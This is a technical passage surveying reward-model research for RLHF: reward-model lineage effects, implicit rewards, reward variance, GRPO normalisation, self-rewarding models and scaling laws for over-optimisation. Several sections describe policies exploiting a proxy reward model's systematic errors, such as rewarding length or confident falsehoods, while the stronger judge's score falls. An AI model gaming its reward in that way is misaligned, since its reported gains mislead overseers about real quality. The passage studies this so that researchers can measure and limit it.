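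The studies disagree about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and the final stage together lowered the score by four points. Reasoning fell the most of the four categories, from 85.8 to 78.5, slightly below the pretrained model's 79.1. The drop is surprising because the final stage was partly meant to improve mathematics, but 69% of RewardBench's reasoning questions concern code. Scores in their Bradley–Terry runs also fell after supervised fine-tuning, from 62.1 to 58.8, so the objective alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

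Malik and colleagues found no overall decline. Safety fell by about three points from the SFT model to the final one, while factuality and mathematics rose by about the same amount or a little more. They trained on up to 350,000 pairs, which may have been enough to restore abilities that a smaller dataset left damaged. Differences in the test questions could also explain the result, but neither explanation has direct experimental support.

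The pretrained checkpoint is therefore a poor choice if accuracy is the goal. The results don't show that any one later training stage is best. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has also gone through preference training after supervised fine-tuning, yet it gave the best result in the second study and came within a point of the best in the first.

### Scores for every token in the vocabulary

Accuracy tests check only whether a reward model agrees with a fixed set of labels, so two reward models with similar accuracy can still score other responses very differently. Malik and colleagues found one such difference when they had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and compared how each reward model ranked the responses to each prompt. Reward models built from Qwen ranked Qwen's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Tulu.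 The effect remained when the team separated the reward models by training data.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for differences more systematically. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Scoring every single-token answer guarantees finding the highest and lowest scores, which sampling might miss.

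Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of starting model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

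To quantify this observation, the 2026 study by Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and tested. The first covers the "Big Two": agency, which concerns individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The second covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The study used the same ten reward models to score 263 Big Two words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

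On the question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the question about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that ranked agency words highly just because they are common or fit the question grammatically should do so for both questions.

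The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the margin was much smaller for the Llama-based models, which averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The results for moral themes are less convincing. Llama-based reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher on the question about the best thing, and Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. Authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same pattern on both questions, which suggests that something other than moral approval, such as familiarity with the words, influenced the scores.

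Size is a possible confound among these ten reward models. Three of the four based on Gemma had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six based on Llama had more than 8 billion. Their developers also used different datasets and training methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the starting models and then trained new reward models under matched conditions.

### From the reward model back to pretraining

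If the difference comes from the starting models, it should appear before any reward-model training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 Big Two nouns by how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each as an answer, using only nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The versions that had only been pretrained showed it too.

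The team also compared two language models as if one were the result of applying RLHF to the other. The policy that maximises the usual RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the model before training and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models. The same calculation works for any pair of models π₁ and π₂ that give every response some probability:

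r₁→₂(x, y) = β log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x).

This is the implicit reward, the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂. DPO uses the same log-ratio. c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the responses rank.

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.3. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.1. If a stray piece of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its log-ratio is 6.9. The code would then rank far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever produce it. To prevent this, Christian and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

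score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. "Freedom" now scores 0.22 and the code almost zero.

They checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this model with the original, using the same chat format as in the fine-tuning, the measure ranked those ten words highest. Another weighting did equally well, but swapping the two models would not simply have reversed its ranking.

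Among the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward for the change from Gemma to Llama. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a symbol for bold text. The team repeated the comparison with seven Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 Gemma-Llama pairs, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual checkpoint.

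The gap generally grew with model size, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. They may concentrate more probability on a single answer, and the weighting gives such answers more influence. The 21 comparisons also used one question and focused on two words.

### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

For the matched training runs, Christian and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the Bradley–Terry loss and gave both models the same pairs, learning rate and number of passes. They trained one reward model from each base on Skywork's 77,000 pairs, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

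The Skywork runs lasted 9,578 steps, and the team repeated the token search every 1,000 steps. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first check and narrowed over the next three. After about a third of the training, the gap changed little and did not close. During training, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families" and "marriages", which brought the two models closer together.

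The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller in runs with more preference pairs, and the team estimates that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

An exploratory run with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct did not follow this pattern. The resulting reward model favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown, and the difference remained at 106,000 pairs. The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore unsafe as a general threshold, since it comes from one pair of starting models and two kinds of value.

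Even much larger datasets may not close the gap with some training methods. Christian and colleagues still found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. The matched runs had a similar but milder limitation because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might narrow the gap faster, but the study didn't test this.

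The main limitation of this research is its focus on one-word answers. People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing in one word, and a slight preference for "freedom" may have little effect on the score of a 300-word answer about careers. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring responses and found similar patterns, but such searches can't check every possible response. The 2026 study also didn't train any policies with its reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would carry over to a finished chatbot.

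Identical human or machine labels can lead to different scores, so the labels can't be the only thing that determines the scores. The experiments don't show which family is closer to human preferences. A developer choosing between two reward models of similar accuracy can check for such differences in scores with little compute. Scoring all 263 Big Two words on all 54 questions takes about 14,000 very short inputs per model, and the same procedure works for any list of words that matters to the application.

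## Matching the reward model to the policy

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model suits a given policy. The benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, and the policy learns from the differences between those scores.

### Llama 2's shared starting point

Meta started its *Llama 2* reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023). If the policy learned in pretraining where a minor poet was born but the reward model did not, the reward model may score a confident false answer as highly as a true one. Training could then encourage the policy to make things up.

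This was a rationale, not a finding from a comparison with other starting models. Meta also kept collecting preference comparisons of the newest chat model's responses and updating the reward models with them, to keep the preference data current with the policy.

### Different tokenizers

Using one model family for both the policy and the reward model also avoids mismatched vocabularies. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from the model's vocabulary. The policy outputs a list of these numbers, and a simple training program passes the list straight to the reward model. If the reward model has a different vocabulary, number 5,000 may stand for a different piece of text. The reward model will then score gibberish instead of the policy's response.

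The program can instead turn the response back into text and tokenize it again. It must then replace the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, since these differ between model families. PPO adds a further difficulty if the value model starts from the reward model, as it did for InstructGPT. The value model makes a prediction at each token, and these predictions are hard to match to the policy's tokens if the two models' vocabularies split the text in different places.

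Malik and colleagues could test reward models from many families with best-of-N, because it needs only one score for each whole response. For PPO, they used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which ruled out those built from Qwen or Gemma.

### The same reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling, using responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They deliberately chose a fairly weak model to generate the responses. They had also tried stronger ones, including Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but more of those models' 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven best-of-16 tasks.

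The benchmark predicted PPO results much less accurately. All 17 runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu preference data. The starting model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used to grade the trained policies.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, Tulu pairs in the training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
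| Tulu lineage, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Within that row, the benchmark score made almost no difference. A reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark was useful for identifying very poor reward models but not for ranking the adequate ones. Three other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed much the same pattern.

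Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a leading reward model's preference data and training settings to train a new reward model from a checkpoint in the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the leading model.

### What else could explain the weaker policies

The mismatched reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had the same size, tokenizer and pretraining. They differed only in later training, so the result doesn't show whether a reward model from another family would do even worse. Meta's argument about shared knowledge doesn't explain the result well, because Llama Instruct and the policy acquired most of their knowledge in the same pretraining.

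The match doesn't have to be exact. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final Tulu 3 model, which had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning after the policy's checkpoint. They worked about as well as the other seven.

The evidence for a lineage effect is limited because all three mismatched reward models came from the same starting model and the experiment used only one policy. Reward models built from Llama Instruct might be unsuited to this PPO setup, whatever the policy. Testing the reverse pairing, a Tulu-based reward model with a Llama Instruct policy, would be a useful check.

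The scale of the scores is another possible cause. All the main runs used a β of 0.05. If one reward model's scores lie closer together than another's, the same β gives the KL penalty more weight in runs with that model. The gap remained when the team repeated the mismatched runs with a β of 0.0325. But that lowers the penalty by only about a third, and score ranges could differ by more.

The reward models built from Llama Instruct could clearly judge Tulu's initial responses, since they picked better answers in best-of-16 than any of the other 14 reward models. But best-of-16 stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. PPO can move further, to responses that the reward model judges less reliably. If PPO reached such responses sooner with the mismatched reward models, that would explain why they were good for selecting answers but poor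 for training.

The second row of the table is also confounded. Malik and colleagues attribute its weaker policies to a mismatch between the prompts in the Skywork pairs and the prompts used in PPO. However, the Tulu pairs also included responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model trained only on Skywork pairs was therefore trained on neither the PPO prompts nor the policy's style of response, and either omission could have weakened the resulting policies.

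### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still give the policy little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which is how much the scores differ across the responses that a given policy is likely to produce. For a prompt x it is

Var(x) = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ],

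where the policy draws the response y and r̄(x) is its average reward on that prompt. The same quantity equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reward variance depends on the distances between them and on the policy.

Their main theorem concerns the training time t needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount γ:

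t ≥ C / V^(1/3).

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If V is 1,000 times smaller and C stays the same, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both true quality and the reward model's score. It guarantees that very low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast.

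The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible response. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for response y is

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)).

If the likely responses have nearly the same score, the difference in brackets is close to zero for each of them and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues also prove that in this case the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but real training estimates gradients from a few sampled responses.

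### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses to the career prompt. Their true quality is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate reward model | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.14 |

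The second reward model wrongly ranks A above B, but its reward variance is 2,100 times the accurate model's. C scores 0.01 above average under the accurate model and 0.5 above under the second, so the gradients for C are 0.003 and 0.167. With the accurate model, one step at a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of C from 33.3% to 33.4% and expected quality from 0.5 to 0.501. With the second, the same step raises them to 39.1% and 0.535.

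The less accurate model is better here only because it still ranks C first. If it had ranked A first, its wide spread would have moved the policy towards the worst answer just as quickly. The spread doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Low reward variance could therefore explain why Malik and colleagues found the same reward models to be good at selection but poor in PPO. One way to test this is to measure how much the scores from the reward models built from Llama Instruct vary on Tulu's responses.

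### How well reward variance predicts improvement

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge, treating its scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which kept every ranking correct but nearly removed the differences between scores on those prompts. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

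The policy was trained with RLOO, which calculates a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The sixth reward model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models produced larger gains than ArmoRM itself, but with longer training, the gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

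These correlations come from six reward models, one of which the team had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. That model alone moves the correlations towards the theory's prediction. In four variations with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with true quality, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 with the reward model's own score. Reward variance is thus a better guide to how fast the score will rise than to how much the responses will improve. In all five experiments, an average of variance and accuracy predicted true quality better than variance alone.

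### Why different policies need different reward models

Suppose one reward model scores response C as 1 and everything else as 0, while another does the same for an equally good response D. If a policy writes C a quarter of the time and D once in 10,000 times, its reward variance is about 0.19 under the first reward model and 0.0001 under the second, so the first will improve it much faster. The second is the better choice for a policy with the two probabilities reversed. Razin and colleagues prove a general version in which both policies start with the same expected quality, so a difference in initial ability can't explain the result.

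They then trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true quality, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
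| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smaller policies had a different best reward model, but the top two for Pythia 1B were practically tied. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three larger policies, though its lead was negligible for the last one. It also has the highest benchmark score of the four reward models, so choosing by benchmark score would have worked well for these policies. The experiment shows that the best reward model can change with the policy, but doesn't show that it usually does.

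RM-Gemma-2B illustrates the risk of choosing a reward model by reward variance alone. It had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it gave the smallest gain in true quality for four of the six policies.

### Whether the argument survives GRPO

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the scores by a constant to increase reward variance didn't change their results, and they warn that it can also amplify noise in the gradient estimates. GRPO rescales each prompt's advantages separately, dividing them by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this as an adaptive step size, with larger steps for prompts whose rewards vary less.

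In the three-response example, GRPO removes the accurate reward model's disadvantage. If a group contains A, B and C once each, their advantages are −1.2, 0 and 1.2 with the accurate reward model and −0.3, −1.1 and 1.3 with the other. C's advantage is now similar with both, and only the accurate model ranks A and B correctly. But *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that rescaling can't help when all the scores are identical.

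Real scores also contain errors, and GRPO magnifies those along with the real differences. Suppose irrelevant details of wording shift each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The model with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 will now put A above C about 24% of the time, and GRPO will treat the mistake as a full-sized difference. The other reward model's ranking will hardly ever change. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate, which is proportional to

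(noise variance) / (K × reward variance),

where K is the number of responses per prompt. Halving the reward variance doubles this limit, and a researcher would need twice as many responses to bring it back down.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as GRPO does, helps when small reward differences are reliable and does harm when they are mostly noise. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a project to train models to improve search, in which random reward differences had a variance of only about 0.00001. GRPO scaled them up until the advantages were effectively random, and training failed. The team solved this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the same change improved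 both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model.

Razin and colleagues repeated part of their policy comparison with GRPO, apparently with two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, GRPO's rescaling keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The better-scoring response gets the same positive advantage whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1, so reward variance should have had little direct effect on the size of the updates.

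The choice of reward model mattered for Pythia 1B. Training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised true quality by 0.131, while training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 0.067. Neither accuracy nor reward variance explains the difference, because both reward models ranked 70% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lower variance. The four reward models gave much more similar results for the two Llama policies.

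RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest rise in its own score for all three policies. Part of the link between reward variance and score gains may therefore come from how researchers measure the gains. If a reward model's scores are widely spread, the same change in the policy produces a larger change in the average score, even if the policy hasn't learned any faster.

A researcher can check both properties before training. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten responses each from the starting policy, which takes little compute compared with a full run. The spread of the scores shows whether the reward model separates the policy's responses, and labels on some of the pairs show whether it ranks them correctly.

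### A policy that judges itself

The closest possible match is a policy that supplies its own reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, starting from Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on examples of answering requests and of grading answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and rated them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-rated responses became a preference pair for DPO, unless their ratings were equal. The model trained on these pairs then repeated the process.

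Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings rose less, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The average length of its responses more than doubled, so some of the higher win rate may reflect the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward long answers.

Self-judging removes any mismatch in tokenizer, lineage or knowledge, but it doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes. A model that has learned a false statement can write it and then rate it highly. *CREAM* (2024) reports that gains can shrink after several rounds for models with about 7 billion parameters, and suggests that errors in the self-assigned ratings accumulate. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the original self-rewarding method doesn't work well for mathematical reasoning and can even make it worse.

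A model's ability to judge can also fall behind its ability to respond. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding soon stops helping because it trains the model mainly to respond and not to judge. It had the model also grade its own judgements and train on those grades. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identifies a problem similar to low reward variance. As the model improves, its worst response to a prompt becomes almost as good as its best, so the preference pairs provide less to learn from. The paper's method maintains the quality gap by taking rejected responses from the original model and chosen responses from a more advanced version. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method achieved a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

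## Training against one judge and measuring with a stronger one

A policy's reward can rise because its responses have improved or because it has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Human grading throughout training could show which, but it is slow and expensive. Many researchers instead use a gold judge, whose judgments they treat as the truth within the experiment, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM.

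### From gold labels to a gold score

Suppose researchers want to know how long they can train a policy against a reward model before the policy's answers get worse. They sample two answers to each of thousands of prompts, including the career prompt, and the gold judge picks the better answer in each pair. They then train a smaller model, the proxy, on these labels.

The policy trains only on the proxy's scores. The researchers save checkpoints during training and use the gold judge to score responses from each one. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold judge's score falls, over-optimisation has begun.

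In an experiment with human feedback, people would supply both the training labels and the evaluation grades. Using models instead costs far less, which matters because differences between checkpoints can be small and plotting a whole curve takes many measurements.

The proxy has to be imperfect, or the policy would have no errors to exploit. Researchers usually ensure this by making the proxy smaller than the gold judge, which also saves memory and compute. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small reward model imitating a large one simulates the real problem of a large reward model imitating people.

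### The 2022 experiment with GPT-3

Several later experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The OpenAI team used the prompts and GPT-3 models from the InstructGPT project. Their gold judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on contractors' comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better.

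The team trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They optimised the policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in most PPO runs. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

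They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N they calculated it from the number of samples:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0 for one sample and about 5.9 for 1,000. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root, d, behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the gold score R closely:

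best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, a larger α means a faster gain in quality, and a larger β means the gain wears off sooner.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves on their data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them than it would be for formulas derived from theory. But they chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

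### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to about 147 samples. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak score rises to 1.25, but it moves to d = 2.5, which takes about 1,407 samples to reach.

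| Samples per prompt | d | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,407 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With either proxy, 16 samples give most of the available improvement. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so with β = 0.25, taking almost ten times the optimal number of samples lowers the score by only 6%.

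For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β e^(α/β − 1).

Because α/β is now in an exponent, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20.1 and raises the peak score to 1.79. The gold score also declines more slowly than with best-of-N, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice.

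A researcher can use these formulas without gold scores from every policy. Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with proxy size, so researchers can use measurements from some proxies to predict the peak gold score for others. They also tested how well curves fitted at small KL divergences predicted gold scores at larger ones.

### Reward-model size, labels and policy size

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β with both methods. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, so the improvement from larger proxies came almost entirely from the smaller β. A policy trained against a larger proxy could therefore move further from its starting point before quality fell, and its peak quality was higher.

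More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

The 2022 data gave no simple formula for the effect of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the highest achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would increase the gain by 15%, and going from 100,000 to a million would increase it by 10%. In the paper's theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer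 with more labels can usefully optimise further.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge built from Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line explained 57%. An ordinary logarithm did almost as well as the formula, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for the exact formula.

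Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

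The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and thought the larger one might exploit the proxy sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can actively manipulate the reward model.

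### PPO, best-of-N and the KL penalty

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for a similar change in the gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on that curve. In this setup, ending an unpenalised run sooner could have given the same gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

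Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score is one point higher, the average gold score is higher by

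Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point from the proxy brings half a point of real improvement. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so the gold score would keep rising.

The stronger judge's score falls only if the proxy's errors become systematic as the policy changes. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy may learn to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues suggest that random errors mainly reduce α, while errors like this one account for most of β.

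Fresh labels on the policy's current responses should reduce such failures, which is why Meta kept collecting comparisons for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

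With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the formula gives a gold score of about 1.8 after one round and about 4.3 after four. These are calculated values, not experimental results. The formula must fail when k is large, because ln k grows without limit.

### Two reward models from one set of human labels

Researchers with human labels can look for over-optimisation without a stronger judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained the policy against a reward model from one half and measured its progress with reward models from the other. This is like using a test set in supervised learning, where a model that has memorised its training examples does worse on new ones.

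They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment every policy used a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another each policy used a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes, trained on the half of the data that the first reward models hadn't used, then scored every policy, which gave 49 training curves per experiment.

The scores from the two halves agreed closely early in training, but later the held-out reward model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust, in line with the results Gao and colleagues reported later that year.

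The held-out model can reveal errors that depend on which comparisons the training model was trained on, but it is less useful for errors that both models make. For example, Bai and colleagues' reward models scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of US elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". If reward models from both halves have this weakness, a policy can learn to write confident mistakes and both scores will rise. Bai and colleagues therefore call the test inconclusive and describe a more rigorous alternative, in which people directly compare saved checkpoints of the policy.

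### Simulated people who disagree

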